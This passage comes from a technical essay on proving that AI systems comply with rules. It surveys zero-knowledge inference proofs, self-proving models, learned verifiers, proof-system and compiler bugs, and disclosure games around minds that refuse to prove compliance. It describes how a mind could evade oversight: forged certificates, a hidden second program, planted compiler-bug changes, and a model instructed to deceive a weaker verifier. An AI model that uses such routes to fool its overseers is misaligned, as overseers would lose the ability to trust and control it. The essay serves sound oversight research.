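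The obstacle is proving the property itself. Verifiers have difficulty showing that small changes to a photograph don't change how an image classifier labels it, so they are far from proving that a large language model follows a rule of conduct. Proofs about training are more feasible but establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so challenges of this size can cover only a tiny sample, and even a correctly trained model may break rules.

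### Distance from the largest models

Developers of the most capable models often don't publish their sizes, so it is hard to say how close these systems are to handling that many parameters. FlashProve reached 400 billion, so size alone is probably no longer the main barrier. Text length is a clearer one. Commercial models can work with hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, but FlashProve's tests used 1,024, and Sable ran out of GPU memory at about 32,000. Longer texts also take more computation per token, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. This also slows the model when it runs without a proof, so the relative overhead of proving may not rise as quickly as the total computation.

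Proving times have fallen rapidly. Solberg compares systems by proving time per parameter and token, which was 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM in 2024 and is 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Sable is therefore 40 to 64 times faster by this measure, though it used a much faster GPU and, unlike zkLLM, doesn't hide the parameters. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model that FlashProve uses, and its proof filled 93.6 GB. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine and proved a somewhat different task, so hardware again accounts for part of the gap between the two systems.

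Progress depends on specialized software as well as faster machines. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, took 104 seconds on an ordinary processor. Sable takes less time to prove 4,096 tokens from a model about 260 times larger, and the rented computing costs 6.4 cents.

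## Experiments with trained models as provers

In Sable and FlashProve, engineers wrote a separate program that produces the proof, and the language model contributes nothing to it. A digital mind might have to find the proof of its compliance itself, because nobody else understands the mind well enough. Researchers have tested whether trained models can learn to convince a verifier, though so far on much simpler claims.

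### Self-proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that answers a question and then proves to a verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of question and prove it sound before relying on it.

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model outputs its answer y, followed by two whole numbers, z0 and z1, as the proof. The verifier accepts if y meets two conditions:

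- y divides both 212 and 159.
- y = 212 × z0 + 159 × z1.

Here z0 = 1 and z1 = −1 work, because 212 − 159 = 53. No false answer can pass, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. A positive y that meets the second condition is therefore at least 53, and a y that meets the first is at most 53.

Amit and colleagues compare three ways of training a model to produce such proofs:

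- In Transcript Learning, the model imitates accepted proofs, which an ordinary program generates with an extended version of Euclid's algorithm.
- In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed some of the time, so Transcript Learning comes first.
- In Annotated Transcript Learning, the model also learns to write out intermediate steps of the algorithm before the proof. The verifier never receives these steps.

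The model had 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved | Correct but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

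The RLVF run took more than a month on one GPU, whereas runs with annotations took about 75 minutes each. The models trained with annotations also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the annotations contained, so they did more than copy out Euclid's algorithm.

Soundness holds for every pair of numbers and every prover, including a model trained to cheat, because it depends only on the verifier. The success rates, however, are averages over the pairs in the test. A trained model only approximates the honest prover that completeness assumes, so for some pairs it may always give the right answer but never prove it.

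A failed proof is very weak evidence against a model that has had little training in proving. At the rates in the table, the verifier would reject 397 of every 1,000 answers after plain Transcript Learning, but only 12 of those (3%) would be wrong. After annotated training, it would reject 40, of which 14 (35%) would be wrong.

Learning to prove a mind's compliance would be harder because nobody has an equivalent of Euclid's algorithm that could generate the example proofs. Amit and colleagues suggest sometimes choosing a proof first and then constructing a problem that it solves, but they warn that a model may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general skill. They also prove that the number of examples Transcript Learning needs grows at most with the square of the length of the prover's messages. This bound is only a rough guide because it relies on a concavity assumption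 that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

The small model is weak evidence of how long a proof current systems can write. Amit and colleagues point out that a version of RLVF has since become widely used for training large language models, and AI agents wrote the machine-checked proof of the substitute result behind MIP∗ = RE.

### Learned verifiers

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a verifier by hand. In 2021, Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, in which the prover and verifier are neural networks that learn by playing against each other. Kirchner and colleagues later trained language models this way and found that the models' solutions became easier for people to check.

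In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) generalize these games and compare several protocols. The verifier's aim is to reach the right verdict. In their main protocol, the prover's aim is for the verifier to accept, whether or not the claim is true, so training rewards the prover for deceiving the verifier about false claims. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this could produce systems that are good at manipulating people.

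| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Claims an ideal version could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract decision problem | 1 | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, competing | One message, then a verdict | MA, a version of NP whose verifier tosses coins |
| Debate | 2, competing | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | 2, unable to communicate | Several rounds | NEXP |

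They also describe zero-knowledge versions of the last two. These add a second verifier and a simulator that tries to imitate that verifier's conversations with the prover. The prover loses points when the imitation is poor.

In the first experiment, small networks had to determine whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier's network so that it could not solve every case alone. With the single-prover interactive protocol, the verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while the other protocols they tested brought no improvement. They attribute this mainly to the task, which lets the verifier pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. This strategy is impossible if the verifier can't send messages and harder to learn with two provers.

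In the second, more realistic experiment, the verifier had to judge whether a Python program met a specification written in ordinary language. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, and the verifiers were copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the two interactive protocols improved accuracy the most, by about 11%.

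Part of that advantage came from a weakness in the training method. The lone verifier rejected too many programs, and training it only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, the lone verifier's accuracy rose a lot while the protocols' average accuracy changed little, so the gap between them must have narrowed.

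Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. The multi-prover version did best at first, and debate did particularly well after the change in training. This is a useful test of reliability, but ten tries against one trained prover are far from guaranteeing soundness.

In theory, a learned verifier could be sound. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the equilibria of their main game are exactly the valid interactive proofs, provided the verifier commits to its strategy first and both parties' scores depend on the worst cases. But training usually improves average performance, which is enough only under extra conditions, such as the worst case in the training data being about as bad as the worst case overall. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instead compares a learned verifier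 with the best one in a chosen class, which doesn't help if every verifier in the class misses the same errors.

A learned verifier is particularly risky when the prover is more capable than any in its training, as a digital mind might be. The greatest-common-divisor verifier would be as safe against such a prover as against a weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day say that nobody should take their current methods as a guarantee of safety.

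### When the verifier is a person

A person may also carry out a sound check badly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes. Three numbers determine what this can guarantee:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
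- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate response.

A false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), even if every botched check ends in a pass. The person keeps checking until the product of these bounds is at most the chosen error rate. If that takes n checks, an honest model with a true claim succeeds with probability at least (ac)^n.

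Suppose that a properly executed check exposes a false claim half the time, that the model always responds adequately, and that the person wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim:

| Chance of executing each check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

Weaker checks make this much worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an organizer checks a conference schedule against one of 100 requirements, chosen at random on each pass. If only one requirement fails, each pass has a 1% chance of checking it. An organizer who is right 90% of the time needs 332 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule falls below 10^-15. The actual chance may be higher, since not every mistake leads to a rejection, but a review that long is still impractical.

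Splitting a hard check into easier ones can reduce the risk of accepting a false result. In a matrix multiplication example from Zhang and colleagues, one complete calculation leaves that risk at 6.2%, above the 5% target. Five small randomized checks lower it to 3.3% and still accept a true result at least 91% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty of each check, and if the complete calculation were half as hard as they assumed, it would also meet the target.

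The value of c must hold whatever the model has said so far. A model could give accurate evidence in a confusing form that makes mistakes more likely, so an average success rate from a study of cooperative models wouldn't be enough.

Zhang and colleagues' data come from simulations in which a second language model plays the human reviewer, and nobody has measured these numbers for real reviewers. This verifier can accept the prover's answer, reject it or challenge part of the argument. The next table shows how often the verifier accepted an answer that the prover never changed, on the 198 expert-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and on 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

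| Questions | Prover and verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

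Haiku was a useful verifier on GPQA, but on HLE it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may lack the knowledge to check the harder claims. If so, a verifier could become useless on questions beyond its abilities, where an overseer would need it most.

In another test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, but the difference could be due to chance. The test covered only these two strategies, and a prover trained to fool Haiku might do much better.

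The simulated verifiers didn't carry out the prescribed checks or count passes, so the results don't test the theorems. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of the runs with ordinary provers, also describes a stricter verifier whose instructions call the exchange an interactive zero-knowledge proof and tell it to challenge by default. These instructions may make the verifier more careful, but they don't limit how often it accepts false claims.

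### From proving answers to proving facts about oneself

In all these experiments, the proofs certify single answers or single programs, not the model that supplies them. An accepted proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 doesn't show that the model will answer the next question correctly, let alone that it would follow a rule of conduct. Zhang and colleagues explicitly say that their guarantees don't cover claims about how a program behaves on every input.

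Models can also learn to prove properties of other programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses feedback from a verifier to train models that write machine-checkable code, though a gap remains between written specifications and verified code. These proofs cover only the code the model writes, so they don't verify the model itself.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, come closer with protocols for proving statistical facts about a model, such as how often its replies are harmful. The prover is usually the model's owner. Suppose the owner claims a rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%. In a simple version of the protocol:

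1. The auditor draws 10,000 random conversations.
2. The owner labels each reply as harmful or harmless. About 500 are harmful, so the owner has to mislabel about 300 to support the claim.
3. The auditor rechecks 100 labels at random, and misses every false one with probability of about 5%.

To detect a discrepancy of size g, the owner has to evaluate a number of replies proportional to 1/g², but the auditor only has to evaluate a number proportional to 1/g. The method still works if the owner and the auditor disagree somewhat about what counts as harmful, as long as their average disagreement is less than g/2.

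These protocols assume that the model doesn't change once the owner knows the sample, which would be a problem for a mind that keeps learning. They also establish only an average, so, like Carlson's sampling tests, they could easily miss a model that breaks a rule in response to one rare phrase. Couteau and colleagues present theorems, not experiments, and their protocols don't require the model itself to prove anything.

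To test a model's proof about itself, researchers could start with the small greatest-common-divisor model. It has only 100 million possible inputs, so they could run it on all of them and find out whether it has some property, such as never giving an answer larger than both input numbers. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train many such models to prove properties of networks from their parameters. Make some of the models violate the property on a single pair of numbers.
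2. Stop training and commit to each model's parameters, since further training would change the subject of the proof.
3. Ask each model to prove that its own parameters guarantee the property for every pair. The proof could list cases and numerical bounds, like those that α,β-CROWN calculates, for a hand-written verifier to check.
4. Count how many compliant models succeed, and compare them with an outside tool that has the same computing resources.

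A sound verifier would reject all the faulty models, so the main uncertainty is how many compliant ones would prove their compliance. A proof from an outside tool would serve the overseer equally well, so requiring the model to produce its own is useful only if it can find proofs that outsiders can't, or if it has a reason to keep its parameters private.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind. One practical obstacle is that even this small model has 6.3 million parameters, far more than it can take as input at once. It would need a way to look them up in parts, or a much shorter description of itself that the verifier could check against the parameters.

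## Faults found in working proof systems

The verifier for greatest common divisors fits in a few lines, but proof systems for ordinary programs are much larger. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a production zkVM checks each run against hundreds of thousands of equations. One missing equation can let a false claim through. Faults of this kind can let a digital mind prove that it complied when it didn't, and other faults can prevent a mind that did comply from proving it.

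### From the rule to the running mind

Suppose an overseer wants proof that an agent obeys its $100 refund limit. There are several translations between the rule and the agent that pays customers, and any of them can contain a mistake.

| Stage | Refund example | A possible mismatch with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | No customer gets back more than $100 per order | – |
| Predicate | Every payment is at most $100 | Two payments of $60 for one order satisfy it |
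| Source program | Code that refuses larger payments | The code doesn't check payments in euros |
| Compiled program | Machine instructions | The compiler drops a comparison |
| Constraints | Equations that every correct run satisfies | An equation is missing, so some wrong runs satisfy them too |
| Proof | A short string that the verifier accepts | A flaw in the protocol lets the prover forge it |
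| Running mind | The agent that pays customers | A different program sends the payments |

A mismatch anywhere in this chain can leave the overseer with a valid proof of the wrong thing. A property proof about the source program would expose the problem with euros, but an execution proof would not. Neither proof would reveal a badly chosen predicate, and trained coders often disagree about predicates.

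In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, describes a shorter chain from properties that should always or never hold, to a specification, to an implementation, to reality. Hatfield-Dodds considers each gap a substantial difficulty, and calls conclusions that ignore a neural network's rounding "completely irrelevant". That is too strong, because rounding mostly matters in borderline cases, though an adversary could search for those.

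Hatfield-Dodds also objects that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model of the world is accurate. This objection is serious for proofs about distant effects, such as whether a DNA sequence is safe for humans, but it matters much less for the refund limit, where the model only has to describe a payment ledger.

### Faults around verified code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several computers cooperate and whose code has machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The verified parts relied on assumptions about their surroundings that turned out to be false. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*,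 a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists the unverified parts: the operating system, the way people use the verification tools, and specifications that guarantee too little or too much.

A more recent test gave a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors, according to the results that jmason.ie (2026) quotes. The test found two bugs outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no one had written a specification to rule out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

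Verified code can also be faulty if its specification is wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in a cryptographic library's mathematical specification of the encryption standard ML-KEM, and one in a correctness proof documented as complete. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, so this is one side's account.

### Missing equations

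A soundness bug in a proof system allows a false certificate, a valid proof of something that didn't happen. A completeness bug causes the opposite failure, a missing certificate, because it stops an honest prover from proving a true claim.

Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *ARGUZZ*, built a tool that tests zkVMs for both. It works as follows:

1. Generate a random program that calculates the same quantity in two or more ways and reports whether the results agree. A correct zkVM must always report that they do.
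2. Run the program normally. A crash or a reported disagreement reveals a bug.
3. Run it again with a dishonest prover that changes one instruction and lets the wrong value spread through the rest of the run.
4. Give the resulting proof to the ordinary verifier. If the program reported a disagreement and the verifier accepts the proof, the zkVM has a soundness bug.

Researchers tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them, RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. The most serious was in RISC Zero, whose equations failed to distinguish between the two numbers that an instruction takes as input. A dishonest prover could obtain a valid proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0, when the correct remainder is 2. The flaw affected every instruction of that form. RISC Zero was in commercial use and had passed security audits. Its developers paid a $50,000 reward, corrected the equations and moved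 all their clients to the new version.

Some programmers write their constraints in specialized languages instead of using a zkVM. *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) tested the software for four such languages, Circom, Corset, Gnark and Noir. Its tool runs a program on two inputs that give different outputs, then splices the records of the two runs, taking the input from one and the output from the other. No correct run could produce this combination, so the software should reject it. The tests found 13 bugs, at least one in each language's software, and one of the Noir bugs earned a $70,000 reward.

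Watzinger and colleagues also repeated the search with the same computing budget but only valid runs, and found none of the soundness failures they had found using spliced records. A missing equation never makes an honest run fail, so years of correct operation are no evidence that a prover can't cheat.

Wen and colleagues use more targeted tests. They used the instruction specification and the structure of the proof systems to derive 60 conditions that the equations must enforce, such as the correct result of dividing by zero. Their tool generates programs that trigger each condition, then alters the record of the run at that step. It found 14 new bugs in four of the six zkVMs tested, and the developers have patched them all. Three of the systems had independently broken the same basic rule, that a certain register must always contain zero.

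| Study | Systems with new bugs | New bugs | False certificates only | Missing certificates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochrainer and colleagues | 3 of 6 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Watzinger and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 4 of 6 | 14 | Some | Some | Not stated |

Eleven of the 14 new bugs were in OpenVM and Pico, where Hochrainer and colleagues had found none. Some may have been in newer code, but a clean result from one tool is weak evidence that a system is sound. Wen and colleagues also tried their tool on 37 known bugs. It found all nine that caused missing certificates, but only 16 of the 28 that allowed false certificates.

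Most of the bugs in the first study caused missing certificates, whereas most of the 37 known bugs, many of them found in professional audits, allowed false ones. The difference probably reflects how people searched. A missing certificate usually shows up as a crash or a rejected proof, but a false one looks exactly like a genuine one, so it is likely to go unnoticed unless someone deliberately tries to cheat.

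False certificates harm everyone who relies on them. In September 2026, the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal because of a bug in the underlying proof system, even though Payy's own constraints were correct. Missing certificates harm the honest prover. One bug in Jolt made proofs fail for runs shorter than 256 steps. If a digital mind needed a proof before it could act, a bug like this could block it because its computation was too short. The overseer would see only that no proof had arrived, and couldn't tell whether the proof system had failed or the mind had refused, broken the rule, or complied without having a proof to offer. Before penalizing the mind, the overseer should at least rerun the computation or try a second proof system.

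### Compiler errors

A zkVM proves that a compiled program ran correctly. If the compiler translated the source program wrongly, even a perfect zkVM will prove the wrong result. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, collected 88 known bugs of this kind that affect Rust, the language developers use for most zkVM programs. They ran an example of each on the zkVMs SP1 and Jolt, once with the faulty compiler and once with a corrected version. The faulty version led to a wrong output for 48 of the bugs on SP1 and 46 on Jolt. They didn't generate proofs for most of these runs, because of the computation required, but a zkVM proves whatever output its run produces.

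Ordinary programs seldom trigger these bugs by accident. For the bugs that had affected SP1, Tan and colleagues compiled 13 programs from ten popular projects with both the faulty and the corrected compilers. In 447 of the 552 cases where compilation succeeded, the two compiled programs were identical. In nine more they differed only in layout, and in the remaining 96 they gave the same output on every input tried. The evidence from those 96 cases is weaker because some programs had only a few test inputs.

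Deliberate use of the bugs is a greater danger. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to propose changes to 20 projects. Each change had to look like a routine improvement, leave the meaning of the source code unchanged, and trigger a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 12 of 366 attempts, across 11 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. Four of the successful changes led to a wrong output, and eight made the program fail on a valid input.

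One of the affected programs proves that a photograph came from a particular camera and that its owner made only the listed edits. After the agent's change, the compiled program ignored one request to darken the image, so a proof would have certified an edit that never took place. Reviewing or formally verifying the source code wouldn't catch this, because the source code is correct. However, Tan and colleagues judged the plausibility of the changes themselves and didn't submit any to the projects, so nobody knows how many a maintainer would have accepted. A digital mind that helped maintain its own source code might not need to deceive a maintainer.

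A compiler with a proof of correctness would solve the problem, but none exists for Rust, and verified compilers produce slower code than ordinary ones. This matters because each extra instruction adds to the computation needed for the proof. Tan and colleagues suggest checking individual compilations instead, which suits a program that seldom changes. A mind that rewrote itself every day would need a new check after each rewrite. Necula's proof-carrying code avoids the problem because its proofs are about the machine instructions themselves.

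### The attack on Fiat-Shamir

Careful engineering could have prevented the faults described so far. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a standard method can fail even when programmers implement it correctly. Their attack targets GKR combined with the Fiat-Shamir transform. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the attack.

Because the challenges come from a hash function, the prover can calculate them in advance. The researchers found that a program can be designed to calculate them too, and to arrange its own workings so that the verifier accepts a false output. Such a program exists for every hash function. It can also be hidden inside a useful program that still gives correct results when run.

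Polyhedra, a company that sells a version of the proof system, quickly issued a patch. Its defence and another that appeared a month later both require the program being proved to be less complex than the hash function, so that the program can't contain it. A digital mind would find this condition hard to meet, because its program would be much more complex than any ordinary hash function.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is. The cryptographer Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that people are unlikely to choose programs that contain the malicious part, and that ordinary bugs in Fiat-Shamir software are a more immediate worry. Ran Canetti considers the attack serious because someone could slip the malicious part into complicated code. The security specialist Bruce Schneier calls the vulnerable cases "highly contrived" in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* and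 doesn't expect practical attacks.

How serious the attack is for a proof requirement depends largely on who writes the program. It is a minor concern if the overseer supplies a simple program, but a mind that designs its own successor could put anything in the program. The overseer can avoid the attack by choosing the challenges at random during a live exchange.

The bugs that worry Thaler can arise when the software leaves something out of the hash. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a system for proving the outputs of models that score other models' answers. It explains that each challenge must depend on the entire public claim and all the prover's earlier messages. Otherwise, a dishonest prover can choose the omitted part after learning the challenge.

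### Verifying the checker

Developers fixed most of the bugs above once they found them, but a fix doesn't cancel certificates that the faulty system has already issued. The overseer would have to demand new proofs from every mind it had certified with that system, and by then a dangerous mind might already be free.

The checker can itself be verified. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) does part of this for a system based on GKR. Its proofs cover the interactive protocol with truly random challenges, but not the Fiat-Shamir transform that the running system uses, so they don't rule out the 2025 attack.

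Verification tools have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that developers found and fixed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, after fuzzing it. Fuzzing also exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on when approving designs. According to *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug*, a brief news item, an AI-assisted attempt to disprove the Collatz conjecture revealed a soundness flaw in Lean's kernel, the part that checks every proof. Lean's developers soon released a patch.

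Verifying the checker is still worthwhile because it leaves the overseer with less to trust. Two independent checkers would be safer than one, since a forged proof would have to pass both. But the gain may be smaller than it seems, because independent teams can make the same mistake, as three did with the register that must contain zero.

### Which computation is running?

Even if everything up to the proof is correct, a mind could run an approved program to produce the proof and a different one to act. A commitment to the program partly prevents this, because the verifier checks that the proof refers to the approved commitment. A system can also tie each proof to one request. *VRMaaS* does this by including the request, the model's commitment and the service's settings in the data that determines the challenges, so a prover can't reuse an old proof for a new request.

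This may be enough for the refund limit, as long as the payment system carries out only certified payments. But a rule against planning to deceive customers applies to all of the mind's computation, and a proof about one program can't show that no other program is running beside it.

Hardware attestation is one way to find out what a machine is running. A chip records which software it loads and signs a statement about that software with a secret key. The overseer has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and the secrecy of the key. *Mjolnir* (2026) lists 34 known security-related bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust (the component such statements depend on). Some of the fixes concerned attestation itself.

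Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that doesn't rely on attestation alone. It is meant for treaties between rival states, so the prover is the state that owns the data centre. Each side distrusts every chip it didn't make itself, even after inspection. The system would work as follows:

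1. Simple devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves the servers, and give the verifier signed hashes of the data as commitments.
2. The owner stores the data.
3. The verifier later picks a random sample, and the owner enters that part of the data into an isolated group of computers.
4. These computers rerun the sampled work, compare it with the commitments, and release only a result in an agreed format.

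Cankaya prefers recomputation until zero-knowledge proofs mature. This fits Solberg's measurements, in which rerunning a language model took less time than checking a proof of its output.

Recomputation can show that the recorded traffic came from the declared program, but a second program that sent nothing over the network would leave no traffic to check. Cankaya therefore adds physical monitoring. Guards or cameras would record who enters the building and which devices they touch, and sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals. The overseer would also compare the declared work with the computing resources available, and have memory wiped so that no hidden program could remain in it. These measures cover only known facilities, so they would not reveal a copy of the mind on a computer elsewhere.

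The design relies on deterrence. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain, and a state that cheats repeatedly needs to be caught only once. Deterrence works less well against a digital mind that expects to be shut down anyway, or that needs to break the rule only once. Cankaya also warns that cheaters could practise on a replica of the monitoring system.

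Proof systems can also raise false alarms. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, faulty software, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. An overseer that excuses every mismatch as a malfunction weakens the deterrent, but one that treats every mismatch as a violation will punish compliant minds. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last, until the cause is clear. A hardware fault could therefore force a digital mind to reveal private data that the proofs were supposed to protect.

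## Game models and laboratory experiments on refusal and control

When a digital mind supplies no proof, the overseer has to decide what to conclude, because the proof system may have failed or the mind may have chosen to stay silent. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly among sellers who know how good their products are and can decide whether to reveal it.

### The unraveling argument

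Grossman and Milgrom each published the standard argument in 1981. Suppose every mind has a quality from 1 to 5 that measures how well it follows the rules, with each level equally common. A mind can prove its quality or stay silent, but it can't prove a false one. It wants the overseer to rate it as highly as possible, and the overseer rates each silent mind at the average quality of all the silent ones.

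| Minds that stay silent | Their average quality | Best mind still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5, which gains by proving |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4, which gains by proving |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3, which gains by proving |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2, which gains by proving |
| 1 only | 1 | 1, which gains nothing |

If every mind is silent, a mind of quality 5 is rated 3, the average, so it does better by proving its quality. The average of the remaining minds then falls to 2.5, which gives minds of quality 4 a reason to prove theirs. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst minds are silent, so the overseer can infer the worst from silence. A compliance predicate has only two outcomes, so unraveling takes a single step. Compliant minds prove that they comply, and the overseer can infer that silent minds don't.

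The unraveling argument assumes that a proof costs nothing, that every good mind has one, and that giving it doesn't harm the mind. It also assumes that the overseer knows all this and that the minds expect the overseer to draw the right conclusion. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces two well-known failures of unraveling to violations of the first two assumptions. Jovanovic and Verrecchia studied senders who must pay to disclose, while Dye, followed by Jung and Kwon, studied receivers who don't know whether the sender has anything to disclose.

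If supplying a proof is as bad for a mind as losing 1.2 rating points, a mind of quality 2 will never supply one, because the proof can raise its rating by at most 1 point, from 1 to 2.

Doubt about whether a mind has a proof does more damage because, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, a sender who has evidence can pretend to have none. Suppose that 20% of minds at every quality have no proof. These minds must stay silent, and their average quality is 3. If the minds of quality 1 and 2 that do have proofs also stay silent, the average for all silent minds is about 2.08. A mind of quality 2 is then slightly better off hiding, while a mind of quality 3 still gains by proving, so unraveling stops early. The overseer overrates the worst minds and underrates the good ones that have no proof.

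Unraveling can also fail when the overseer has few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) cites earlier work showing that such discreteness may prevent full unraveling and let senders withhold information. For example, suppose the overseer can only release a mind or keep it confined, and releases any mind whose expected quality is at least 3. If the minds' average quality is exactly 3 and they all stay silent, the overseer releases them all, so even the best mind gains nothing by proving its quality.

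### Reasons to refuse

A mind might fail to supply a proof for at least five reasons:

- It doesn't comply.
- It complies but has no proof, as is unavoidable for some minds under a prohibition such as the one on opening the safe.
- It has a proof, or could find one, but can't afford the computing. For a mind that mostly reads, proving every step can take more than 50 times as much computing as the work itself.
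- It values its privacy, and the proof or the claim would reveal something it wants to keep to itself.
- It objects on principle, perhaps because it thinks the overseer has no right to ask, or because it doesn't want to set a precedent for other minds.

The overseer often can't tell these apart, so "refuser" here means any mind that supplies no proof, whether it can't or won't.

How strongly a refusal is evidence of noncompliance depends on how common the four innocent reasons for refusing are. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 minds comply, and that the proof system is sound and free of bugs, so the other 100 never supply a proof.

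| Compliant minds that refuse | Number | All refusers | Share of refusers that don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 2% | 18 | 118 | 85% |
| 20% | 180 | 280 | 36% |
| 50% | 450 | 550 | 18% |
| 100% | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 minds are non-compliant and that all 100 refuse a request to prove compliance. If 20% of the compliant minds also refuse, a refusal raises the probability that a mind is non-compliant from 10% to 36%. Most refusers are still compliant, so an overseer who punished every refuser would punish 180 compliant minds along with the 100 non-compliant ones. If only 2% of compliant minds refuse, the probability rises to 85%.

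The probability that a refuser breaks the rule also depends on the share of all minds that break it. If only 10 of the 1,000 are non-compliant and 2% of the rest refuse, about 20 compliant minds refuse, and that probability is only about 34%.

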